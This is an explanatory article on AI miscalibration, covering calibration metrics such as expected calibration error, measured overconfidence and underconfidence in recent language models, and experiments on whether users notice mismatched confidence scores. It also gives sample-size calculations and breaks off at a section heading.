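# Whether showing an AI's confidence and track record helps people notice that it is miscalibrated

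## What miscalibration is and what a user can see of it

An AI assistant is miscalibrated when the confidence it states does not match how often it is right. For example, if only seven in ten of the answers it marks "90% sure" are right, a user who trusts the 90% will expect one error in ten and get three. Psychologists and computer scientists have run controlled experiments to find out whether users notice such a mismatch, what information helps them notice it, and whether noticing it improves their decisions.

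An AI's confidence score is the probability it attaches to a single answer, expressed as a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, so nine in ten of the answers given at 90% should be right, and six in ten of those given at 60%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the definition now usual in machine learning, that an AI is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*, the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right with probability *p*. An overconfident AI states more confidence than its accuracy warrants, and an underconfident AI (some papers write "unconfident") states less.

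An AI can be calibrated without being useful. A program that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. It lacks discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration and discrimination can vary independently. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) used a simulated AI that was right half the time in every condition. They made it overconfident by raising all its scores, for right and wrong answers alike, while keeping the distance between the two groups the same on a log-odds scale.

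### Putting a number on the mismatch

The most common summary figure is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

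Here *M* is the number of bins, *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. A score of zero is perfect. Two invented assistants, each with 100 answers, show how the score behaves.

| Assistant | Answers | Stated confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| A | 50 | 60% | 60% | none | 0 |
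| B | 50 | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| B | 50 | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |

Assistant A has an ECE of 0.10. Its confidence averages 75% and its accuracy is 65%. The difference is also ten points because the assistant isn't underconfident in either bin. Assistant B has an ECE of 0.20, but its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%. It is overconfident on half its answers and underconfident on the other half, so the errors cancel in the averages. It also has no discrimination, since an answer marked 90% is no more likely to be right than one marked 50%.

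Assistant B is a problem for the many people who define calibration by averages, because it counts as well calibrated by that standard. On the leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of very hard academic questions, Scale AI describes a well-calibrated model as one whose average confidence is close to its accuracy. In the two experiments of *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked users directly whether an AI was miscalibrated, and they sorted their simulated AIs by the same standard.

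ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins. If all of B's answers go into a single bin, its ECE falls from 0.20 to zero. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns of this sensitivity and ranks models by a different score. ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, as *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out. That paper therefore also reports the signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident AI and negative for an underconfident one. Assistant B's signed gap is zero even though its ECE is 0.20, so both numbers are needed to describe it.

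### How far off current models are

In a preregistered test of 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. That nine-point gap averages over errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and nearly all of them were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average and had a 9.6% chance of being right. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard tests and too low on easy ones. If so, whether an AI is overconfident depends on the kind of question as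 well as on the AI.

Newer models can also be overconfident or underconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six of them the same chart-reading quiz. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% confidence on average and was right 84.3% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 stated 89.3% and was right 97.1% of the time. The average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within a percentage point of its accuracy. This is one company's audit, with about a hundred scored answers per model. That is too few to rank the models, but the difference between Gemini and Fable is too large to attribute to chance. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and likewise found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four question types and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite severely overconfident on two.

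The largest recent gap comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each. For the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the stated probabilities averaged 61.7%. The model settled nine of them (10.3%), and its ECE was 0.513. The set-up probably explains part of this gap, because a model that chooses problems it rates highly will tend to choose ones it has overrated. The model also gave its probabilities before working on the problems, so they are not quite the same as confidence in a finished answer.

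The model's discrimination was much better than its calibration. It gave a conjecture it later settled a higher probability than one it failed to settle about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It settled two of the 42 conjectures to which it gave probabilities in the fifties, and three of the eight in the eighties. A mathematician could have used these probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first, but would have been badly misled by reading them as the actual chances of success.

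### What a user can be shown

All these measurements require knowing the correct answers. People who consult an assistant usually don't know them, so whether they can notice miscalibration depends on what the designer shows them. The designer can show four things: a confidence score, a stated accuracy, outcome feedback and a calibration statement.

A user cannot tell from a **confidence score** alone whether an AI is miscalibrated. Calibration is how closely the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, and the score shows only the confidence. "90% sure" looks the same on the screen whether such answers are right 95% or 70% of the time. A thousand more scores would only show the user how often the AI claims to be sure.

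Without other evidence, users can judge the AI only by their own knowledge. Someone who knows some of the answers can check the AI against them. Someone who only has opinions can watch how often the AI agrees, but agreement is an imprecise measure of accuracy. Suppose each question has three options and the user gets 65% right alone. If the user and the AI err independently, and wrong answers fall evenly on the remaining options, the two will agree in about 51 cases out of 100 when the AI is 70% accurate and in about 56 when it is 80% accurate. Over a few dozen questions, an AI that states 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time would therefore look almost the same to this user as one that is right 80% of the time.

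A **stated accuracy**, such as "this system is right 70% of the time", gives users the missing quantity as an overall average. A user who keeps a rough average of the AI's confidence scores can compare the two figures and see whether the AI is overconfident or underconfident on average. This would reveal assistant A's miscalibration, since its figures are 75% and 65%, but not assistant B's, since both of its figures are 70%.

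The figure also has to come from questions like the user's own. In another part of his audit, Sánchez had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer questions from a folder of financial documents. It was right 85.2% of the time when the folder held only the relevant documents and 67.5% when it held irrelevant ones as well. The questions were the same in both cases, and a user shown the higher figure while working with the fuller folder would have had the wrong yardstick. (Sánchez reports that several of his conclusions are sensitive to how the answers were graded, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

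**Outcome feedback** means telling the user, after a case, what the right answer was, or whether the AI or the user was right. In principle, it can give the user the most information of the four. A user who remembered every confidence score and outcome could reconstruct the calibration curve and detect miscalibration in assistant B as easily as in assistant A. In practice, this requires a good memory and many cases, since even a well-calibrated AI is wrong one time in ten when it reports 90% confidence.

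The form of the feedback also affects how much a user can see of miscalibration. If a user choosing among three options overrules the AI and learns only that their own choice was wrong, they still do not know whether the AI was right.

A **calibration statement** is a message that the AI is overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, so the user doesn't have to infer it. Someone must first have measured the AI's calibration on suitable questions, and the user must believe the statement. A user who knows only the direction of the error also can't tell how much to correct for it. Li and colleagues explained "overconfident" to their participants with the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the AI those participants then worked with was off by ten points.

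### Four outcomes that studies measure

A study can give users any of this information and then look for quite different effects.

**Detection** is the user's correct judgement that an AI is over- or underconfident. Li and colleagues measured it after a round of practice with a single question that had three options: unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Li and Steyvers instead had participants repeatedly judge whether the AI was right after seeing its confidence score, then compared how often people believed the AI at each score with how often it was right. Strictly speaking, this measures mental recalibration, which means adjusting a stated confidence up or down to correct for a known bias. A person might learn to discount a 90% confidence score without being able to say that the AI is overconfident, so the two methods may give different results.

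**Trust** is an attitude that researchers measure with rating scales. Li and colleagues used seven-point scales to ask separately about trust in the AI's predictions, its confidence scores and its overall capability.

**Reliance** is the behaviour of following the AI. To measure it, researchers usually have the user answer, see the AI's answer and then answer again, and count how often the user switches. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means not following it when it is right. Li and colleagues call these misuse and disuse. They define disuse as covering every task in which the user "did not switch" to a correct AI answer. Read literally, this includes tasks where the user agreed with the AI from the start, so Li and colleagues' rates may not be comparable with those of a study that counts only disagreements.

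**Decision accuracy** is how often the user's final answer is right. Studies commonly report it as a gain over the accuracy of the answers users gave before they saw the AI's advice.

A user who notices that an AI is overconfident may trust it less and follow it less, but this can leave them with worse answers. Suppose an AI states 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while the user is right 65% of the time alone and can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. If the user always follows the AI, they will be right 70% of the time. If they detect the overconfidence and stop following it, their accuracy drops to 65%.

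## Experiments that asked users whether the AI was miscalibrated

In two online experiments with 126 people each, Li and colleagues had participants work with an AI and then asked them whether it was miscalibrated. In both experiments, a third of the participants worked with an overconfident AI, a third with an underconfident one and a third with a well-calibrated one. Participants in Experiment 1 saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Those in Experiment 2 also received a calibration statement and feedback on their practice cases.

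Li and colleagues posted the paper in February 2024 and revised and retitled it in September 2025. The percentages below come from the earlier text, which some stored copies under the newest address still contain. The revision keeps the 126 participants per experiment and the finding that most users missed the miscalibration.

### The photo task

Participants looked at city photos and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They first answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer, with its confidence shown as a percentage and as a pointer on a coloured bar, and could keep or change their own. Without the AI's help they got 65.1% right. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues also describe a slider on which participants set their own confidence, which then appeared next to the AI's.

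Li and colleagues used a scripted AI with prepared answers and confidence scores, so they could hold its accuracy at 70% for everyone and change only its confidence. Its confidence averaged 60% in the underconfident version, 70% in the well-calibrated version and 80% in the overconfident version. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 42 people to each version.

All participants did ten practice cases and then filled in a survey. The survey began by defining "unconfident", "well-calibrated" and "overconfident", with a numerical example of each, and asked which described the AI so far. Li and colleagues then measured reliance and decision accuracy over thirty more cases without feedback. Participants therefore judged the AI's calibration from ten cases, in which the overconfident AI was right seven times when its confidence scores implied eight.

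Participants in Experiment 2 had three aids during practice:

- **A calibration statement.** Before the first case they read which kind of AI they were about to work with. For the underconfident AI, the page explained that its confidence was lower than its accuracy, as when an AI claims to be 70% sure and is right 90% of the time. For the overconfident AI it gave the opposite example, with a warning that such an AI often sounds surer than its answers deserve. Users of the well-calibrated AI read that its confidence closely matched its accuracy. Everyone had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they understood.
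- **Feedback after each case.** The screen showed whether the participant's final answer was right. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues add that a short countdown before the next case served as a penalty for wrong answers.
- **Accuracy totals.** After the tenth case, participants saw how accurate they and the AI had been.

### How many people noticed

Without the aids, 12 of 42 people (28.6%) recognised the underconfident AI and 11 of 42 (26.2%) recognised the overconfident one. With the aids, the numbers rose to 32 (76.2%) and 31 (73.8%). Both gains were 20 people out of 42, or about 48 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 29 to 66). The groups were too small to estimate the size of the gain precisely, but chance is very unlikely to explain it.

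The answers of all six groups, converted from Li and colleagues' percentages into numbers of people, give a fuller picture:

| AI | Aids | "Unconfident" | "Well-calibrated" | "Overconfident" | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | No | 12 | 28 | 2 | 28.6% |
| Underconfident | Yes | 32 | 8 | 2 | 76.2% |
| Well-calibrated | No | 6 | 32 | 4 | 76.2% |
| Well-calibrated | Yes | 4 | 30 | 8 | 71.4% |
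| Overconfident | No | 4 | 27 | 11 | 26.2% |
| Overconfident | Yes | 0 | 11 | 31 | 73.8% |

Guessing among three options is right 33% of the time, so participants without aids did slightly worse than guessing at recognising a miscalibrated AI, though with 42 people per group the difference could easily be chance. But their answers don't look like guesses, because 87 of the 126 people in Experiment 1 called their AI well-calibrated, and the number was almost the same for each of the three AIs. Most people seem to have assumed that the scores were about right unless something suggested otherwise.

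This default also explains why 76% of the people with the well-calibrated AI got the question right without any aids. They gave the answer that most people gave about every AI, so their success is only weak evidence that they noticed the good calibration. Counting all three AIs together makes sense because someone who always answers "well-calibrated" then scores 33%. By that count, 55 of 126 people (44%) were right without aids and 93 of 126 (74%) were right with them, which is still a large gain of 30 points.

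In Experiment 1, 29 of the people with a miscalibrated AI called it unconfident or overconfident, and 23 of them were right about which. A chi-squared test on the experiment's nine counts gives a p-value of about 0.01, so people's answers depended on which AI they had.

Whether these 23 people noticed a mismatch is less clear. The AIs were all 70% accurate and differed only in how high their confidence scores were. A participant who took "overconfident" to mean "gives high numbers" would have chosen it more often for the AI that averaged 80% confidence than for the one that averaged 60%, without comparing confidence with accuracy. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to keep the scores at 80% and vary the accuracy, for example using AIs that were 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. If people still called the AI with 70% accuracy overconfident more often than the others, they would have to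 be responding to its mistakes.

### Being told and then asked

The jump to around 75% in Experiment 2 is hard to interpret because participants had read the answer before they reached the survey question. The survey's definitions of "unconfident" and "overconfident" also repeated the calibration statement word for word. Someone who had paid no attention to the AI's scores could have answered correctly by recognising a paragraph they had read a few minutes earlier.

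Recall alone could explain the whole gain for both the overconfident and the underconfident AI. If about two-thirds of participants repeated the statement and the rest answered as people did without aids, the gain would appear even if nobody had learned anything from the feedback.

That account fits badly with the results for the well-calibrated AI. If two-thirds of its users had also repeated what they had read, the share of right answers would have risen from 76% to about 92%, but it fell to 71%. Either "well-calibrated" is a much harder label to remember than "overconfident", or something in the practice cases led people to disbelieve a true statement. The feedback could plausibly have done this, since it showed these participants that the AI had been wrong on three cases out of ten, and an AI that makes that many mistakes may seem too sure of itself even at 70% confidence. The number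 who called it overconfident rose from four to eight, which fits this explanation but is too small a change to confirm it.

About a quarter of participants in Experiment 2 (33 of 126) contradicted the statement they had read and ticked. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues suggest that these people may have reported what they perceived while working with the AI, which could differ from the label, or may have had their own idea of what "overconfident" means. The survey's definitions make the second reason less likely, but they leave room for a related one. The survey defined a well-calibrated AI as one whose confidence "aligns closely" with its accuracy, and its examples of miscalibration used a gap twice as large as the real one. A participant who correctly noticed a ten-point gap could reasonably have decided that this was close enough to count as well-calibrated. As this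 explanation would predict, all 11 people who got the overconfident AI wrong in Experiment 2 called it well-calibrated, and eight of the ten who got the underconfident AI wrong did the same.

Inattention could produce the same errors, and the survey cannot distinguish participants who forgot the statement from those who weighed it against the evidence and rejected it. To help tell them apart, an experimenter could falsely tell some users of a well-calibrated AI that it was overconfident, give them the same feedback as everyone else, and explain the deception afterwards. Users who repeated the false label would be relying on the statement, and those who corrected it on what they had seen.

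### Which of the aids did the work

Participants in Experiment 2 received all three aids together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. Any of the three might have been enough alone. The calibration statement gives the answer outright, and the feedback after each case lets an attentive user count at least some of the AI's mistakes.

The accuracy totals may have helped users more than it seems. According to the first version of the paper, the overconfident AI's confidence scores in the practice cases ranged from 75% to 85%, and the underconfident AI's from 55% to 65%. A user who remembered no score below 75% and then saw that the AI had been right 70% of the time could tell that it was overconfident without averaging anything. In the later version, Li and colleagues describe a wider spread, of up to 15 points on either side of the average, which would make the comparison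 less obvious. If most of the gain came from the totals, a designer could achieve it by displaying one number, but if it came from the statement, someone would first have to measure the AI's calibration.

The statement also explained what miscalibration is. People in Experiment 2 read this explanation before the practice cases, so they could watch for miscalibration as they worked. People in Experiment 1 first read the definitions in the survey, after the ten cases were over, and had to recall how the AI had performed. Some of the gain may therefore have come from knowing what to look for, which a designer could teach without knowing whether a particular AI is overconfident or underconfident.

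It is also unclear whether participants were randomly assigned to receive the aids. In the first version, Li and colleagues describe a single experiment in which they randomly assigned people to receive the aids or not. In the later version, they describe two consecutive experiments, with random assignment only to the three AIs. The group sizes and detection percentages are the same in both versions. If the later description is right, the most important comparison, between people with and without aids, is between two batches of volunteers who might have differed in other ways.

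Participants in the two experiments differed in at least one way, their education. Among those with the overconfident AI, seven of 42 people in Experiment 1 had a master's degree or doctorate, compared with 17 of 42 in Experiment 2. This can't explain the result, because even if everyone with a postgraduate degree had noticed the overconfidence and nobody else had, the imbalance would have produced a difference of 24 points, half the difference that Li and colleagues found. Familiarity with the three cities was almost the same in all six groups. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the package as a whole helped people name the AI's bias, even if the participants in the two experiments took part at different times.

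A factorial design would separate the effects of the aids. It would independently vary whether each participant got the calibration statement, feedback after each case, and accuracy totals, making eight combinations. One combination would repeat Experiment 1 and another would repeat Experiment 2. Everyone would read the definitions of all three kinds of AI before practice, so that learning the concept would no longer depend on being told which kind of AI they had.

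With three AIs, this design has 24 groups. At 42 people per group, it needs 1,008 participants, four times as many as Li and colleagues recruited. For each AI, the experimenter could then compare 168 people who had a given aid with 168 who didn't, and estimate the aid's average effect to within about 11 points. Li and colleagues compared 42 people with 42, which gives a margin of error of about 19 points.

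The design would also show whether the aids overlap. For example, accuracy totals might help a lot on their own but add nothing for users who have already read the calibration statement. Overlaps are harder to measure than average effects. With 1,008 people, the difference between the effect of the totals with and without the statement would have a margin of error of about 21 points, and reducing that to 11 would take around 4,000 people. A smaller study could drop the statement and test only the feedback and the totals. That would answer the more useful question of whether people can detect miscalibration from evidence without being told about it.

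### The kind of miscalibration these users saw

Li and colleagues classified their AIs by average confidence, and in the practice cases, which came before the survey, they kept the scores close to that average. Participants were therefore judging an AI whose confidence was too high or too low by a fixed amount. (In the first version they describe the thirty later cases as more varied, with scores that rose and fell with the AI's accuracy on easier and harder photos, but by then participants had already answered the detection question.)

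Real models are often less uniform. Michael and colleagues found that the same models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easier ones, so none of the answers to a three-option question describes such a model well. Under Li and colleagues' standard, a user who noticed both of assistant B's errors in the earlier example would be marked right only for answering "well-calibrated".

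The size of the gap also limits the results. Ten points is realistic, since it is close to the nine-point average that Michael and colleagues measured across 11 models, but it provides little evidence about larger gaps, which people might notice without any aids. Li and colleagues also caution that users may behave differently when the stakes are high, as in medicine, and that confidence expressed in words might have different effects from percentages. Because the AI was scripted, the results don't depend on any language model of 2024. They could still be out of date if people who now use AI every day are slower to assume that its confidence scores are right.

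### Other ways of measuring what people noticed

Newer experiments with miscalibrated AIs have mostly measured outcomes other than whether people noticed the miscalibration. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues compared well-calibrated and miscalibrated confidence scores in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, and examined reliance, decision accuracy and how useful people found the AI. These outcomes are not a substitute for measuring detection. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the aids that helped people recognise a miscalibrated AI did not significantly improve their final answers.

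In 2026, Li and Steyvers (a different Li) came closer to measuring whether people notice miscalibration. Their 200 participants judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was right, using only its confidence score and feedback on their earlier judgements. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was or how well its scores were calibrated. Over the 50 trials, their judgements came to follow its actual accuracy more closely, whether it was overconfident or underconfident. Since participants saw no statement about the AI's calibration, this improvement must have come from experience, whereas the gain in Li and colleagues' Experiment 2 could have come from such a statement.

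These judgements are still an indirect measure of what a person believes about calibration. Li and Steyvers paid one cent for each correct judgement, so a participant who had worked out that answers marked 80% are right 70% of the time would earn the most by saying "correct" for every one of them. Their responses would then look like those of someone who believed such answers were always right. This mattered little in the experiment, because the AI's scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. It would matter a great deal for an AI like the one in the photo task, where the best response to nearly all the practice scores would have been the same.

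A numerical question would avoid both this problem and the vagueness of "aligns closely". After the practice cases, an experimenter could ask, "Of 100 answers that this AI marks 80%, how many do you think are right?" A reply of 70 from someone working with the overconfident AI would show that they had noticed the bias and how large they thought it was. The experimenter could repeat the question for other scores to test whether people notice when an AI is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others.

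## How many cases it takes to notice

Most participants in Li and colleagues' first experiment missed a ten-point gap between an AI's confidence and its accuracy. They had seen only ten practice cases, without feedback, so they may have had too little evidence to notice it. One way to check is to calculate what an ideal observer, who remembers every case and weighs it correctly, would conclude from the same evidence. The calculations below are this reference's own and use numbers from the photo task: an AI that claims 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time, three possible answers, and users who get about 65% right alone.

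### If the user learns the right answers

Suppose the AI states 80% confidence every time, its errors are independent, and the observer learns after each case whether it was right. The observer assumes the AI is either 80% accurate, and so well calibrated, or 70% accurate, and so overconfident.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the results favour one possibility over the other. Here it is the probability of the results if the AI is 70% accurate, divided by their probability if it is 80% accurate. Each right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.8, and each error multiplies it by 0.3/0.2. After seven right answers and three errors, the ratio is

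$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.8}\right)^{7}\times\left(\frac{0.3}{0.2}\right)^{3}\approx 0.393\times 3.375\approx 1.3$$

This is very weak evidence. An observer who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely would now put the chance of overconfidence at 57%. The ratio grows if the AI goes on getting 70% right:

| Cases | Right answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of overconfidence, from even odds |
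|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 30 | 21 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 100 | 70 | 17 | 94% |

Chance can easily hide a ten-point difference in accuracy over ten cases. An AI that is 80% accurate gets seven or fewer right about 32% of the time, and one that is 70% accurate gets eight or more right about 38% of the time. After seeing ten cases from one of them, an ideal observer would correctly identify which AI it was only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

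Researchers planning an experiment usually look for the number of cases that gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. For a two-sided test of whether the AI is 80% accurate, the standard approximation gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3}}{0.10}\right)^{2}\approx 137$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The square roots measure how much single results vary at each accuracy, and the 0.10 is the gap. Users don't need evidence this strong before they start double-checking an AI's answers, but even after 30 cases there would still be a 30% chance that the AI was well calibrated.

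### If the user has only their own answers

Users who never learn the right answers can still compare the AI's answers with their own. The two agree when both are right, or when both make the same mistake. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, the user's is *u*, their errors are independent, and wrong answers fall evenly on the two wrong cities, then

$$\text{agreement}=a\,u+\frac{(1-a)(1-u)}{2}$$

For a user who is 65% accurate, this gives

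- 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 / 2 = 50.75% with the 70%-accurate AI
- 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 / 2 = 55.5% with the 80%-accurate AI

The ten-point gap in accuracy has shrunk to less than five points of agreement. Putting these rates into the same sample-size formula gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.555\times 0.445}+0.84\sqrt{0.5075\times 0.4925}}{0.0475}\right)^{2}\approx 860$$

One case with feedback therefore gives about as much evidence as six without it. If the AI agreed with the user on five of ten cases, the likelihood ratio would be 1.06, which would raise a 50% probability to 51%. Even if it disagreed on eight of the ten, the ratio would be only 1.9.

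The number of cases depends heavily on how much the user knows:

| User's accuracy alone | Agreement with 70%-accurate AI | Agreement with 80%-accurate AI | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (guessing) | 33.3% | 33.3% | No number is enough |
| 50% | 42.5% | 45% | About 3,100 |
| 65% | 50.75% | 55.5% | About 860 |
| 80% | 59% | 66% | About 370 |
| 90% | 64.5% | 73% | About 220 |
| 100% | 70% | 80% | About 137 |

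These figures are optimistic because they assume that users know their own accuracy exactly. A user who is 58% accurate agrees with an 80%-accurate AI about as often as a 65%-accurate user agrees with a 70%-accurate one. Users who overrate their accuracy by seven points could therefore mistake a well-calibrated AI for an overconfident one, and seeing more cases wouldn't correct the mistake.

### What makes the gap easier or harder to see

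Larger gaps take far fewer cases to notice. If an AI states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a user who gets feedback needs fewer than 30 cases for the same 80% chance of noticing the gap.

An error is also stronger evidence of overconfidence when the AI claims very high confidence. When an AI claims 99% confidence, an error is ten times as likely if its true accuracy is 90% than if it is 99%. For the AI that claims 80%, an error is only 1.5 times as likely if its true accuracy is 70% than if it is 80%. A user who catches one mistake in an answer marked "99% sure" therefore has stronger evidence of overconfidence than a user who sees the photo-task AI fail three times in ten.

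Shared errors have the opposite effect. A photo of an ordinary street might mislead both the user and the AI into naming the same wrong city. If their errors were independent, the 65%-accurate user and the 70%-accurate AI would both be wrong on 10 or 11 photos in 100. If they were both wrong on about 14 instead, they would agree 55.5% of the time, as often as the user would with an independent AI that was 80% accurate. A correlation of only about 0.14 between their errors would therefore make the overconfident AI look well calibrated, however many photos the user saw.

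Confidence that varies from case to case makes miscalibration harder to notice mainly because people have to remember a rough average. In the later version of Li and colleagues' paper, the scores vary by up to 15 points around the average. If scores were spread evenly over that range around 80%, and the AI's chance of being right was always ten points below its score, an ideal observer would need about 118 cases. That is fewer than the 137 needed when every score is 80%, because errors at 95% are so informative. But a person who remembered the average as 75% would be looking for a five-point gap, which takes about 610 cases to notice even with feedback.

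Variation matters more when the size or direction of the bias also changes with the score. A user then needs enough cases at each level to tell whether answers marked 60% are right about 60% of the time and those marked 90% about 90% of the time.

### Evidence that people use agreement

Li and colleagues write that participants without feedback adjusted their trust based on how well the AI's answers matched their own, but didn't test this. The best direct evidence comes from Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021). They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their dates again. Each worker made a prediction, saw the AI's, and could then change their own.

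People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases and mostly agreed on them, but the majority was right on only 14. Lu and Yin scripted three AIs that matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three were right 70% of the time, and the workers got no feedback. The AIs agreed with the workers' own first answers 45%, 67% and 90% of the time, so workers who took agreement for accuracy would have thought the third AI twice as accurate as the first.

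Workers trusted the AI more, and thought it more accurate, if it had agreed with them more often. These workers also switched to its answer more often on ten further cases, where all three AIs gave the same answers. The difference between the groups with the most and the least agreement was about half a standard deviation. They followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the extra reliance didn't help them pick out its good answers.

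In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. The revealed accuracy significantly affected how much people relied on the AI, while their earlier agreement with it no longer had a significant overall effect. People seem to use agreement mainly as a substitute for accuracy, and largely drop it when they get the real figure. Detecting miscalibration also requires comparing accuracy with the AI's stated confidence, which these experiments couldn't test because none of the AIs stated any.

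Counting every agreement equally is also wasteful, since agreement on a guess says little about the AI. Suppose a user knows the answer for certain in half the cases and guesses at random among the three options in the rest. This user is right two-thirds of the time overall, about as often as the participants in the photo task. By counting all agreements, they would need about 775 cases to detect the ten-point gap. By ignoring the guesses, they would need 137 cases to which they knew the answer, or about 274 in total. (This works only if the AI is equally accurate on both kinds of case. It may not be, since the questions a user can check are likely to be the easy ones.)

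Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people give an adviser's agreement more weight when they are sure of their own answer. Their participants judged which of two boxes held more dots and then heard advice from virtual advisers, presented as people. In the first experiment, 46 participants heard from four advisers about 100 times each. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and their errors were independent of the participants'. Even without feedback, the more accurate advisers had more influence on participants' answers. Participants without feedback also rated the more accurate advisers as more competent, but there were only 23 people in that group and the difference was not statistically significant.

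Pescetelli and Yeung also varied what they call the advisers' calibration. Two of the four advisers were always right when they said "I'm sure", while the other two were just as accurate when they sounded unsure as when they sounded sure. In this report's terms, that is a difference in discrimination, because all four sounded sure equally often. Advisers whose confidence was informative had more influence, again even without feedback. People can therefore learn something about how informative an adviser's confidence is from their own judgement alone, but this experiment doesn't show that they can tell when an adviser is too confident overall.

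The second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, because it repeated most of their mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed with them only 60% of the time. Participants without feedback rated the advisers' competence by agreement, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Accuracy still had a small effect on how far they followed the advice, so they may have learned more about it than they could report. Participants with feedback rated the advisers mainly by accuracy.

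In a third experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung used three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, differing only in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed most often when they felt sure, but with feedback they gave that adviser the lowest. These results only partly support confidence weighting, because the adviser who agreed most often when participants felt unsure did not get the lowest ratings without feedback, as confidence weighting predicts.

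Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect in a later study, *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*. They had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, and arranged for an AI to agree with each person on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. The level of agreement had little influence on how much people relied on the AI afterwards. More agreement made people more confident in their own predictions, but only if they had received no feedback.

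These results need not conflict with the earlier ones. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, and participants got only 45% of these two-choice cases right. Agreement with someone who does no better than chance is no evidence of accuracy, so an ideal observer would have ignored it too. The researchers also showed the AI's probabilities and told everyone that it was well calibrated, which gave people less reason to look for other clues. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a study of how to help people rely on AI appropriately, notes that only a few works have examined reliance when feedback is scarce, and cites Lu and Yin.

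People without feedback seem to use roughly the right evidence, though an AI that shares their mistakes easily misleads them. In the photo task, that evidence was almost worthless after ten cases, so participants could have reasoned well and still called the overconfident AI well calibrated. Someone who began 60% sure that the AI was well calibrated should still have been about 59% sure after agreeing with it on five photos out of ten. Even with full feedback showing that the AI got seven right and three wrong, that person should have been 53% sure, so "well-calibrated" would still have been the best answer.

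## Confidence scores shown on their own

Most people in the photo task who saw only answers and confidence scores called their AI well calibrated. Research on human advisers helps explain why they didn't start by assuming that the scores needed checking.

### Why confident advisers persuade

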